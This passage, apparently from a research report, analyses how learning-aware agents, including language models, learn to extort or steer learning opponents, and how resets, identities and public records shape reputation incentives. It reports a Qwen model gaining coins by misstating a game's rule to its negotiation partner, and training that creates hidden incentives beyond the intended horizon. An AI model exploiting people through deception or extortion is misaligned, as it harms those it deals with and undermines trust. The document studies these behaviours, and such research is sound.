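In these theorems, the optimizer knows it faces a learner and follows a mathematician's plan instead of learning one through training. The results show that an agent would often profit by taking losses to steer a learner, but not whether an agent that starts without this knowledge would discover the strategy.

Chicken shows why that could be difficult. If a second simple learner replaces the optimizer and its opponent has gone straight ten times, the learner's totals are 10 for swerving and 0 for going straight, so it keeps swerving. Each crash would earn it 0 instead of 1, so any learner that credits an action only with its immediate payoff would rate going straight as worse. It would have to add up its reward over at least 16 rounds to see a gain.

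Random experimentation won't necessarily help. If the agent goes straight in one round out of ten and swerves in the other nine, the gap in the opponent's totals grows by 8 every ten rounds instead of shrinking. The agent needs about ten straight runs in a row, and at that rate the chance of this in any given ten rounds is one in ten billion. In the pricing experiments, small language models likewise started too few price wars to learn from them. A learning-aware agent has a clearer signal to learn from, but it still has to escalate at a short-term loss often enough to learn from the results.

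The final behaviour of two trained agents can also mislead, because one can end up dominant without having taken any losses. Suppose the opponent's totals for swerving and going straight start level, and it happens to swerve when the agent happens to go straight. The agent gets 3 immediately, the opponent's total for swerving moves ahead, and the opponent may give way from then on. To find out whether an agent has learned to accept losses to make its opponent give way, researchers would need to start it against an opponent that is already going straight and see whether it accepts a run of crashes that it could have avoided by swerving.

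## Extortion by agents that anticipate how others learn

Learning-aware agents, which add up their reward over a series of episodes, find ways to steer opponents that learn between episodes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they mostly learn extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the other player's best reply while taking the larger share of the gains. Like a reputation for toughness, extortion changes an opponent's behaviour to bring later reward. But an extortioner doesn't have to sacrifice reward by fighting, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the step that lowers its immediate reward is usually cooperating.

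### How extortion works

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can fix the ratio in which the two players share the gains, whatever the other does. Their strategies depend only on the previous round, and a longer memory doesn't help the other player escape. Call the extortioner X and the other player Y, with long-run average scores s_X and s_Y, and let P be the payoff when both defect. X can choose its chances of cooperating so that

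s_X − P = χ (s_Y − P)

where χ is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, X's gain over mutual defection is always three times Y's.

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this strategy has an extortion factor of 3:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that X cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only Y defected | 1/2 |
| Only X defected | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. X then scores (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 a round and Y scores (7 × 3)/11 = 1.91, so their gains over mutual defection are 2.73 and 0.91. Y has no better reply, and if Y always defects, both players average 1 in the long run.

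The amount X can gain by extortion is limited. As χ grows, X's best score approaches 4.33 and Y's falls towards 1, and at a score of 1 Y has no reason to cooperate.

X sacrifices payoff only in the rounds where it cooperates, because defecting always earns more in a single round. Against a Y that always cooperates, X could get 5 by defecting, but it accepts 3 in most rounds so that Y keeps cooperating. An agent that learns this strategy has learned to give up some payoff to influence an opponent, but that is weak evidence that it would escalate a conflict at a loss.

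Y is the player with a reason to defect at a loss. Press and Dyson compare Y to the responder in an ultimatum game. Defecting lowers Y's payoff by 0.91 a round and X's by 2.73, which might persuade X to accept an even split of 3 each. Y would recover its losses from a 100-round refusal if at least 84 rounds of fair play followed. But if X has fixed its strategy and, in Press and Dyson's words, "gone to lunch", refusing brings Y only losses.

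A naive learner never refuses for this reason, because it only looks for changes that raise its own score against X's current strategy. Press and Dyson simulated such a learner against an extortioner with χ = 5. In every run, the learner reached the outcome that was best for X, where X scored 3.94 and the learner scored 1.59.

In extortion, the side that adapts more slowly has an advantage. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that when two separate populations evolve against each other, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it, extortion can emerge in the population that evolves more slowly.

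### From LOLA to M-FOS

Press and Dyson derived their strategies with algebra. Machine-learning researchers wanted agents that would discover for themselves how to influence a learner. They call such influence opponent shaping. The best-known early method, from 2018, is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness).

Where a naive learner takes the opponent's play as fixed, a LOLA agent works out how the opponent would update and tries to raise its reward against the opponent it expects to face after that. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, uses a version in which agent A adjusts its parameters θ_A, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to increase

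V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η ∇_B V_B(θ_A, θ_B))

V_A and V_B are the agents' average payoffs. The term with η is the update A expects B to make, and a larger η means A expects a larger update. B's update depends on how A plays, so A can influence what B learns by changing its play.

In Hutter's ultimatum game, an agent that anticipates how others learn can learn to refuse money. A proposer offers either $5 or $2 out of $10. The responder always accepts $5 and has to learn how often to accept $2. Let p be the chance of a $5 offer and a the chance that the responder accepts $2. The responder earns 5p + 2(1 − p)a on average, so a naive responder always learns to accept more often. The proposer earns 5p + 8(1 − p)a, so it learns to offer $5 more often only while a is below 5/8.

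Suppose p and a are both 0.5, and the responder expects the proposer's next update to change p by 0.05 × (5 − 8a). Accepting slightly more often would raise the responder's earnings at a rate of 0.9 if p stayed at its updated value. But it would also make the proposer's update less generous, which would lower the responder's earnings at a rate of 1.6. The net rate is −0.7, so a LOLA responder learns to refuse more often.

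This is a form of holding out, but whether it appears depends heavily on the learning rule. Hutter found this push towards refusal with LOLA for some combinations of p and a. The responder always learned to accept more often with SOS (Stable Opponent Shaping), a variant that limits how strongly an agent tries to shape its opponent.

LOLA's main success, according to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), was that two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where naive learners defect. The paper also notes that LOLA requires knowing the opponent's learning rule and accounts only for the immediate effect on the opponent's updates.

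M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), from 2022, removes both restrictions. Each trial consists of several episodes. The opponent learns between episodes, and the agent is trained to maximize its total reward over the whole trial. The agent can then learn from experience how its play affects what the opponent learns. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers did not expect this kind of training to produce such complex strategies.

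### Learning to extort a naive learner

Meulemans and colleagues explain what such agents learn and why, starting with a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Each agent consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Because the agents are this simple, the researchers can calculate exactly how a change in one affects what the other learns.

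The learning-aware agents learned to extort the naive learners they trained against, even when they started out always defecting. Meulemans and colleagues compared the results of 64 runs with Press and Dyson's formulas for extortion strategies. The formulas fit the learned behaviour well but random strategies poorly.

The researchers then replaced exact calculation with reinforcement learning and the five probabilities with a neural network that remembers earlier episodes. Each trial had 20 episodes of 10 rounds. The trained agent kept defection low early in a trial and exploited its opponent's cooperation near the end. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule, which in this set-up put too much weight on the current episode, defected from the start and received less reward. As in Press and Dyson's example, the better strategy gives up the gain from early defection.

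The same training made agents less aggressive in a two-player version of Clean Up, where a successful zap freezes the other player for five steps. Naive players that learned alongside a learning-aware agent learned to zap less, and they did more of the cleaning than the agent did. They also earned more than naive players paired with agents trained by other methods. A freeze wastes time that both players could spend producing apples, so an agent that profits from its partner's work has a reason to discourage fighting. We can't tell from the lower zapping rates whether the agent achieved this by zapping partners that didn't clean.

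### When both sides extort

An extortioner can do well only if the other player gives in. Suppose two players both use an extortion factor of 3. Each player's gain over mutual defection must then be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. With the usual payoffs, each scores 1, although either could score 1.91 by always cooperating instead.

Meulemans and colleagues took agents that had learned to extort naive learners and trained them against each other, and both became cooperative. During this training, each agent updated as if the other's strategy were fixed, so each gave in to the other's extortion as a naive learner would. Since both gave in, neither ended up with the smaller share.

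Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents during training reached cooperation, while groups of only learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection. Playing against naive learners teaches an agent that it can influence others, which moves it from constant defection towards extortion. Playing against other extortioners then pushes it towards cooperation. In a group without naive learners, no opponent changes its strategy during a trial, so an agent never sees how its behaviour affects what others learn.

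LOLA agents can end up in a stand-off. Meulemans and colleagues varied how many of the opponent's future updates each agent simulated, from 1 to 20. Two agents that simulated only a few updates learned to cooperate, but two that simulated many earned little. Their low rewards looked like the result of constant defection. To check, the researchers froze one of the 20-update agents and trained a new naive learner against it. The naive learner learned to cooperate on unfair terms, which it did because the LOLA agent gave it some reward for cooperating. The original pair had earned little because both agents were trying to extort each other.

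Each agent simulates its opponent making a series of naive updates, starting from the opponent's current strategy. After a few updates, the simulated opponent still resembles the real one, which is also an extortioner, but after 20 it has given in. Both agents therefore keep to their terms, because each predicts that the other will yield.

Both LOLA agents lose reward in this stand-off. The naive learner, which changes only to raise its own reward, learned to accept the LOLA agent's terms, so accepting them must have brought more reward than refusing. Each LOLA agent gave up that gain when it faced the other. The stand-off also depended on the agents' predictions about learning, since rewards rose again when the researchers added an ordinary naive update, which responds to the opponent's current play.

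This is good evidence that anticipating another agent's learning can cause both agents to hold out. It is weaker evidence about what agents would discover for themselves, because the anticipation was built into LOLA's update rule and the agents calculated its effects exactly. The losses are also mild for a conflict, since neither agent ends up worse off than under mutual defection.

Hutter found a more destructive form of extortion in the game of Chicken. Each player gets 30 if both swerve and loses 30 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets 0 and the other gets 40. The agents play single rounds and can partly predict each other's choice. Two naive learners always ended up with one going straight and the other swerving, and small differences at the start determined which did which. When one of two LOLA agents anticipated its opponent's learning more strongly than the other did, it could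 win by going straight most of the time.

When both agents anticipated strongly, the outcome depended on how their updates were calculated. With the approximate formula in LOLA's original version, both agents could end up going straight, each expecting to force the other to swerve. SOS agents made the same mistake with the approximate formula, although they were designed to avoid this kind of overconfidence. With exact calculations, two LOLA agents that anticipated moderately most often both swerved. The crashes therefore came from agents that predicted their opponents badly, and an agent that predicted better would have had less reason to keep going straight.

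Developers may still want to deploy agents that try to win such contests. Hutter treats the choice of η as a game between the people who train the agents. Among the LOLA agents, an η of 3 scored best, or within about a point of the best, against every opponent tested. An agent with an η of 3 averaged 33 points against one with an η of 1. But two agents with an η of 3 averaged only 21 points, less than the 30 each would have got if both had swerved. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gained no advantage from anticipating more strongly than its opponent, and most pairs cooperated.

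### Extortion within a single episode

The learning-aware agents described so far either calculate an opponent's updates or collect reward over a long trial while the opponent's weights change. Weis and colleagues showed that neither method is necessary. They used ordinary reinforcement learning on separate 100-round games, in which agents adapted to their opponents in context.

Training against many fixed strategies makes an agent adaptable, and an opponent trained against a frozen copy of such an agent learns to extort it. When the researchers then trained two of these extortioners against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and further training reinforced the cooperation.

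These effects occurred together in the full experiment, where agents played half their games against other learners and the rest against fixed strategies, and the agents learned to cooperate. Weis and colleagues got this result with both a standard reinforcement-learning method and a new one in which the agent learns to predict how a game will unfold.

They then removed one part of the setup at a time. In one version, agents trained only against another learner. In the other, they told each agent about its opponent at the start, giving it either the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy or a label identifying another learner. Both versions ended in mutual defection.

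In the second version, an agent already knows its opponent's type, so it doesn't have to infer it from the opponent's moves and has little reason to learn to adapt during the game. The opponent then can't influence it by playing differently, so neither extortion nor the cooperation that follows from it begins. This fits the chain-store model, where fighting benefits the chain only if entrants are unsure what type of chain they face.

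The result matters for language models because they also adapt in context and train on text from many sources. Weis and colleagues expect that the same process could produce cooperation among these models. It could also produce extortion when an adaptable model meets an opponent that has trained against it.

However, the networks were small and played only the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers chose 100 rounds because networks of this size behave over that many rounds much as they would in an endless game. We therefore can't tell from the last round whether an agent would stop trying to influence its opponent once influence was useless.

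### Language models that steer a learning opponent

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted M-FOS to language models in a method called ShapeLLM. They used copies of Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. One copy, the naive learner, received only the rules and the moves from the previous round, and updated its weights after every episode. The other, the shaper, also received a running tally of the trial's outcomes, and updated its weights only when the trial ended.

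After training, each pair played 100 more games. The researchers used a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Their Chicken game was the one from the previous section, except that each player lost 5 in a crash. In matching pennies, each player picks heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent | What the opponent could guarantee itself |
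|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper got 3.96 a round, more than even extreme extortion could produce. An extortioner has to leave its victim with more than the payoff from mutual defection, or the victim has no reason to cooperate. With these payoffs, Press and Dyson's formula limits the extortioner to less than 3.67 a round. The shaper exceeded that limit because its opponent kept cooperating for 0.10 a round when it could have had at least 1 by defecting.

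The opponent therefore failed to defend itself, as it did in matching pennies, where choosing at random would have raised its average payoff to 0. A no-regret learner would have avoided both results in a long game. These naive learners were much easier to exploit than those in the Stackelberg value theorems. One likely reason is that a model that almost always cooperates gets little evidence during training that defecting would raise its payoff.

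During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it again. It kept cooperating for longer against opponents that started out less cooperative. It seems to have learned how much cooperation it had to offer, which is a form of investment but not an escalation.

Chicken is a better test of escalation. The opponent's score of 1.01 makes sense there, because a player facing someone who goes straight gets 1 for swerving and −5 for crashing. Early in training, the shaper began going straight much more often, and the opponent swerved. When two naive learners played each other, either could end up as the one that swerved.

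The researchers also varied how the opponent started out, which comes close to testing whether an agent will accept crashes to make an opponent yield. The payoffs imply how much a shaper would have lost at first by going straight:

| Opponent's initial chance of going straight | Average from going straight | Average from swerving | Shaper's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25% | 1.00 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
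| About 50% | −1.00 | 1.50 | 2.99 |
| About 75% | −3.00 | 1.25 | 2.95 |

In all three cases, going straight was initially the worse choice, ignoring its effect on the opponent. Against the most aggressive opponent, it would have earned the shaper more than 4 points a round less than swerving. The shaper still ended up going straight almost every time, while the opponent swerved.

Extra information alone doesn't explain this. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a naive learner a tally of outcomes in the current episode and matched it with an opponent that often went straight at first. The naive learner gave way in every run and got 1.00 a round, while a shaper won against an opponent with the same starting behaviour.

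The shaper may instead have won because it learned more slowly than its opponent. Its learning rate, which sets how far its weights move in each update, was at most a tenth of the opponent's, and it updated only once for every five updates by the opponent. In Chicken, a player that changes slowly can win because the faster one gives way first, much as extortion can emerge in the more slowly evolving of two populations. The naive learner with the tally didn't have this advantage. Researchers could test this explanation by slowing a naive learner to the shaper's pace. If it also won against aggressive opponents, the shaper's success would be poor evidence that it had learned to accept losses for later gains.

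The same method produced cooperation when the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to 6. The shaper then steered its opponent into cooperating, and the opponent's payoff averaged 2.86. Training an agent to anticipate learning lets it influence its opponent, and the payoffs determine whether it uses that influence to exploit the opponent.

### Larger models

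Experiments with larger language models partly address the same question. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy when they trained against copies of themselves. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to play a negotiation game against a frozen copy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, run at low reasoning effort. In each round, the two players talk and then divide ten coins that are worth more to one of them. The Qwen model learned to take a growing share, sometimes by misstating the rule that determined who valued the coins more.

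The larger model's weights never changed, so the smaller one had found a weakness in it rather than steered its training. This is closer to Weis and colleagues' training against a frozen agent, but the smaller model relied on misleading messages instead of rewards and punishments.

Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen models with Advantage Alignment, a cheaper descendant of LOLA. LOLA itself is impractical for language models because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. An ordinary learner reinforces an action according to its advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than expected. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage at time t, A₁(t), with

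A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × [discounted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages]

where A₂(t) is the opponent's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. If the agent has recently done well, the added term reinforces actions that help the opponent. If it has done badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt the opponent.

Agents trained this way usually cooperated with one another and retaliated against greedy partners. When the researchers trained a new agent against a frozen one, the new agent learned to cooperate, so the retaliation worked as a deterrent. Every run with β set to zero ended in greedy behaviour, as did two of the eight runs with the full method.

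These models learned to defend themselves by retaliating, but they didn't have to give up any reward to deter greedy partners later. A player in the coin game always gets more coins in the current round by asking for more. Agents trained to maximize the pair's total reward kept cooperating with greedy partners and earned 17.5 a round, while the retaliating agents earned 26.2.

### The victim is the only audience

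None of these experiments includes an observer. The agent's behaviour changes only the victim's weights or context, so the agent would have to start from the beginning to steer a new opponent.

The victim's learning also isn't specific to the agent that taught it. The naive learner in ShapeLLM sees the rules and the last pair of moves but nothing that identifies the other player. Once it has learned to swerve, it would probably swerve for any opponent that goes straight. A different aggressive agent that met it later would then collect a payoff of 3 per round without going through any crashes. An agent that trains others to yield therefore also benefits its rivals, whereas a chain store that fights an entrant keeps the benefit of being feared.

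Meulemans and colleagues trained agents with reinforcement learning. Without being told which kind of opponent they face, these agents extort naive learners and cooperate with other learning-aware agents, whose weights stay fixed during a trial. This is what we would expect if they extort only opponents they can teach, but they may simply be reacting to how the two kinds of opponent play. Researchers could test this by freezing a naive learner partway through a trial. An agent that extorts in order to teach should change its play once it detects that its opponent has stopped learning.

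## How resets, lasting identities and public records change the incentive

An agent that takes a loss to look tough can recover it only if it has enough later encounters and its later opponents know or remember what it did. Designers influence both conditions when they choose how long an episode lasts, when to wipe memories and who can see the agent's record. These choices can determine whether the same fight leaves the agent better or worse off overall. But learning agents may not learn to fight for a reputation even when doing so would benefit them.

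### When a fight breaks even

Suppose a fight costs an agent c now and raises by d the chance that each later opponent yields. Each time an opponent yields, the agent gets g more than it would otherwise. If n later meetings count towards its reward, and it discounts each by a factor of γ, the fight pays when

c < d × g × N, where N = γ + γ² + … + γⁿ

N is the discounted number of later meetings. With c = 1, g = 2 and d = 0.1, each later meeting adds 0.2 before discounting, so N has to exceed 5. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent needs six later meetings, because five give N = 4.85 and six give 5.79. It needs eight at 0.9 and fourteen at 0.85. At 0.8, no number of later meetings is enough, because N can't exceed 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4.

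The chain-store game fits this formula. A fight lowers the chain's payoff by 1. If it keeps every later entrant out, then d = 1 and g = a. With infinitely many towns, the fight is worthwhile if γ is above 1/(a + 1), which matches Kreps and Wilson's threshold for patience.

The formula assumes that the effect of a fight doesn't fade. If opponents see only an agent's last three meetings, N can't exceed 3, and the fight in the example is worthwhile only if d is more than one sixth.

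### How training choices enter the condition

Episode length limits how many future meetings a reputation can influence. If the agent's reward stops counting when the episode ends, a fight in the last meeting can't bring any later benefit, whatever the opponent remembers. An uncertain ending works like extra discounting. If play has a 20% chance of stopping after each round, even a perfectly patient agent can expect only four more rounds on average.

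Discounting often applies to each time step rather than each meeting. In a simulation like Clean Up, 100 steps might pass between conflicts. A discount factor of 0.99 per step then amounts to 0.37 per meeting, and N can't exceed 0.58. An agent whose discount factor per step looks high may therefore have almost no reason to fight for a reputation.

A reset can mean several things. Refilling the lake with fish does not by itself change the condition. Wiping the opponents' memory sets d to zero, unless they have already learned something that stays in their weights. Ending the period over which reward counts sets N to zero. *Scheming AIs* (2023) similarly distinguishes what people would intuitively call an episode from the "incentivized episode", the period whose consequences directly affect how training adjusts the model. For learning-aware agents, the incentivized episode is the whole trial,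 so a loss before a restart can lead to more reward after it.

The incentive to build a reputation depends as much on the opponents as on the agent's own objective. If an opponent neither learns nor remembers, d is zero and the agent gains nothing from patience.

An agent also needs a lasting identity to collect the gain itself. Suppose an opponent learns to yield but can't tell ten rival agents apart. It yields to all of them, and the agent that fought plays in only about a tenth of the opponent's later games. In the example, ignoring discounting, the fight would be worthwhile only if the opponent played more than 50 later games. But telling agents too much about one another can also remove the incentive, as when Weis and colleagues told agents in advance whom they faced.

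If buyers recognise a language model but can't tell its copies apart, a copy that refuses a low offer improves the offers to all the others but bears the whole loss itself. A copy trained on its own profit would do better to leave the refusing to others, which is the second-order free-rider problem again. If training instead rewards the copies' combined profit, the gains to the other copies count too.

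Third parties who see the record add to the number of later meetings. An agent that will meet an opponent only three more times has an N of at most 3. If four other opponents read about the fight and each meets the agent once, N can reach 7. But they may respond less strongly than the opponent that suffered in the fight, which would lower the average d.

### Tracing a later gain back to one fight

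Even when a fight would bring a later gain, a learning agent has to connect that gain to the fight. Meulemans and colleagues explain why this is difficult when the opponent learns from a batch of games played in parallel, as reinforcement learners usually do. In a batch of B games, one action accounts for only about 1/B of the opponent's update, but the update changes how the opponent plays in all B games of the next batch.

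With batches of 100 games and the same numbers as before, a fight in one game raises the opponent's chance of yielding by only 0.1/100 = 0.001. Over the next batch, this gains the agent 100 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.2, as much as it would have gained from an opponent that learned from a single game. The fight still produces a net gain if more than five batches follow. But an agent that counts only the gain in the game in which it fought gets 0.002 per batch, so it would need more than 500 batches.

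Meulemans and colleagues' training rule corrects this by crediting each action with the later rewards from the whole batch. The M-FOS rule lacks this correction, which explains why it did worse in their experiments.

Even with correct accounting, noise makes the effect of one fight hard to detect. If the opponent yields about half the time, chance alone typically shifts the total score over 100 games by about 10 points, fifty times the 0.2 points that the fight contributes. An agent would need thousands of batches to detect the effect. Fighting in all 100 games would lose the agent 100 points and gain it about 20 in each later batch, which is much easier to detect. But an agent that experiments independently in each game will almost never fight in all 100.

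### Training that looks further ahead than intended

Designers can also lengthen an agent's horizon by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners with a discount factor of zero, which should maximize only their current reward. In one test, a learner plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. N is zero for this learner, so it should defect, and learners trained in the ordinary way nearly always did.

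The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They didn't change the reward or the discount factor, but learners in large populations now often cooperated. A learner that has been cooperating is already receiving the benefits when the learners are compared, so it tends to survive. More frequent comparisons strengthened the effect. Larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, also strengthened it.

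Plain Q-learning could go wrong even without this selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learner with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so its cooperative moves mostly followed other cooperative moves and earned more than they would have after a defection. As a result, it overestimated the value of cooperating.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner arrived next. Cooperation fell almost to its normal low level in most versions of the test. The remedy worked poorly in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had sped up changes in users' interests.

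The sacrifice in this test is an act of cooperation, so the result isn't direct evidence about escalation. But selection could similarly favour agents that fight at a loss. Suppose a firm trains several bargaining agents on one deal at a time, has them deal with the same buyers for a year, and then keeps the most profitable agent. It could end up keeping one that refused low offers early on and received better ones later, even though that agent's training counted only what happened within each deal.

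### Learning to use a public record

A public record should make it easier to learn to build a reputation, because every later opponent can read it. But the Q-learners that Anastassacos and colleagues trained mostly ignored their public labels, so d stayed close to zero. The horizon was long enough for a reputation to matter, since each episode had 200 encounters and the discount factor was 0.99.

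The researchers then replaced some of the ten learners with fixed agents that help only partners with a good label. When the recipient gained five times what the helper gave up, cooperation rose abruptly once two of the ten were fixed agents.

The break-even condition predicts this jump. A good label lasts only until the agent's next move, so it affects only one later encounter. If only the fixed agents act on labels, helping now raises the chance of receiving help next time by 2/9, since two of the nine partners are fixed. The expected gain is 2/9 × 5 × 0.99 = 1.1, just above the payoff of 1 that the agent gives up by helping. With one fixed agent, the gain would be 0.55. By the same reasoning, agents might learn to build a reputation for toughness if enough of their opponents already backed down from known fighters.

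The task is harder when agents also have to assign the labels. In that version, the learners cooperated only about 30% of the time, even with half the population fixed.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had more success with a method called COOPER. Ten agents start each 50-step episode with neutral ratings of one another and share their ratings with neighbours in a network. They learn from the game's rewards how to rate others and how to act on the ratings, though the method also nudges each agent's ratings towards its neighbours' average. Groups of these agents learned to cooperate, while agents trained with a standard algorithm and no reputation information ended up defecting.

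In another experiment, Song and colleagues placed one COOPER agent among agents that defect against anyone whose rating is 0.5 or lower. Each act of cooperation raised the agent's rating with its partner by 0.25, so it had to cooperate several times before others cooperated with it. It learned to do this, and its partners began to cooperate with it and eventually with one another. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to accept early losses to build a reputation with observers, at least when the observers already respond to ratings.

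In a mixed group, the COOPER agent cooperated slightly less with agents that always cooperate, but it didn't exploit them fully. Song and colleagues suggest that it held back because news of the exploitation would have spread. Running the same group with information sharing switched off would test that explanation.

### Gossip and changing partners among language models

Language models can build a reputation for helping without any special training. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models play a game in which a donor can give up 1 so that a recipient gets 5. No two agents meet twice. In some versions, the recipient broadcasts a message about the donor to everyone. They prompted each agent to pursue its own long-term reward.

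In a game with no fixed end, the four models that the researchers class as reasoning models donated between 69% and 100% of the time with gossip and never without it. We would expect this pattern if the models donated to build a reputation, because observers couldn't learn of a donation without gossip.

The researchers also varied the discount factor in the game. Donors become recipients in the next round, so a donation that secures help in return pays if 5γ is at least 1, or γ is at least 0.2. These are the percentages of rounds in which agents donated when gossip was possible:

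| Model | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 97 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69 | 36 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 73 | 65 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The first three models nearly stopped donating when donating could no longer benefit them. GPT-4o mini, which the researchers class as a chat model, donated almost every time regardless, so its donations are poor evidence of reputation-building. Some of the models refer to the game's equilibrium in their written reasoning, so they may be applying a textbook result, and an unfamiliar game would be a stronger test.

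*CoopEval* measured the effect of changing partners by testing six models in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The scores below put universal defection at 0% and full cooperation at 100%:

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One game only | 7% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| New partners each round, with each partner's recent record | 32% |
| The same, with the records of earlier partners as well | 23% |

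The study proves that cooperation can be an equilibrium in all the repeated arrangements, so the low scores with new partners come from how the models played. A bad record hurt an agent, since models defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But an agent did worse with a good record than with no record, so it had little reason to build a good one.

The records also covered only three rounds, and the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so N was at most 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95. The fight in the example would then be worthwhile only if it raised each later opponent's chance of yielding by more than 26 percentage points.

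In *CoopEval*, models with changing partners cooperated more when the game was likely to end sooner. This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' results, but the two studies covered different ranges. *CoopEval* tested continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, all above the 0.5 from which steady cooperation can pay in its Prisoner's Dilemma, while Zhu and colleagues tested values on both sides of their threshold. Some models may respond to whether the future matters enough for cooperation to pay, without adjusting finely to how much it matters.

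### Records of helping and records of fighting

All these records track helpfulness rather than toughness, and none of the agents has to fight at a loss to earn a good reputation. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines reputation as a measure of cooperativeness and makes each agent's training reward depend on its neighbours' ratings. The fixed agents in Song and colleagues' experiments lower a partner's rating whenever it defects, even if it was punishing a defector. Under Anastassacos and colleagues' rule, refusing to help a bad partner counts as good behaviour, but the refusal also spares the agent the loss of payoff that helping would bring. Zhu and colleagues' agents can criticise a defector without losing any payoff.

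A record of fighting could hurt the agent that fought. Suppose later buyers learn that the machine seller refused an offer of 70. Some may open at 75, which earns the seller an extra 5, but others may buy elsewhere, which loses it a profit of 10. If more than a third of the buyers who react go elsewhere, the refusal reduces later profits. In that case, longer memories and wider publicity make refusing less attractive. Lasting records therefore encourage escalation mainly where opponents can't easily avoid the agent, as in Chicken or the chain-store game.

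### Which conditions hold for language-model agents in 2026

Reinforcement learning for language-model agents usually treats each attempt at a task separately, so N is zero beyond the current attempt. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the horizon by adding up reward over three attempts, with a discount factor of 0.6 between them. At the first attempt, the later two have a combined weight of 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96, far below the 5 that the example needs. The paper's tasks, such as puzzles and simulated shopping, also have no opponent to intimidate.

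*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to Tic-Tac-Toe and a simple form of poker. It trains the agent to maximize its reward in the last of three games, so losing the first two matters little if it helps the agent win the third. This would strongly encourage early fights against an opponent that could learn to yield. But each opponent in training followed a fixed strategy, so the agent could only discover the opponent's weaknesses, not teach it to yield.

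Several of the experiments in earlier sections come closer to the necessary conditions:

| Training of language models | Later play that counts | Can the opponent respond to earlier play? |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Two more attempts, worth 0.96 in total | No opponent |
| Yang and colleagues | The last of three games | No, its strategy is fixed |
| Bergemann and colleagues' bargaining | The rest of one negotiation | Yes, within that negotiation |
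| *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* | The rest of 16 periods | Yes, within the episode |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper | The rest of five episodes | Yes, it learns between episodes |

None of these set-ups lets a third party see how the agent treated an earlier opponent. They can therefore teach an agent to influence its current opponent, but not to build a reputation with observers. Multi-agent reinforcement learning doesn't by itself change this, because agents can train together for millions of games without lasting identities or any record of past play.

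Companies that deploy agents can supply some of these conditions without retraining the model. A bargaining agent with persistent notes can recognise a returning buyer, and new buyers can see its past refusals in a shared log. Refusing a low offer may then increase its profits, even if it never did in training. But the agent would refuse only if it worked this out from its context, as Zhu and colleagues' models did when they donated, or already had a habit of refusing. If the company later trains or selects models on their profits over many customers, reinforcement learning could also strengthen the behaviour.

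## Language-model agents in crises and clashing tasks

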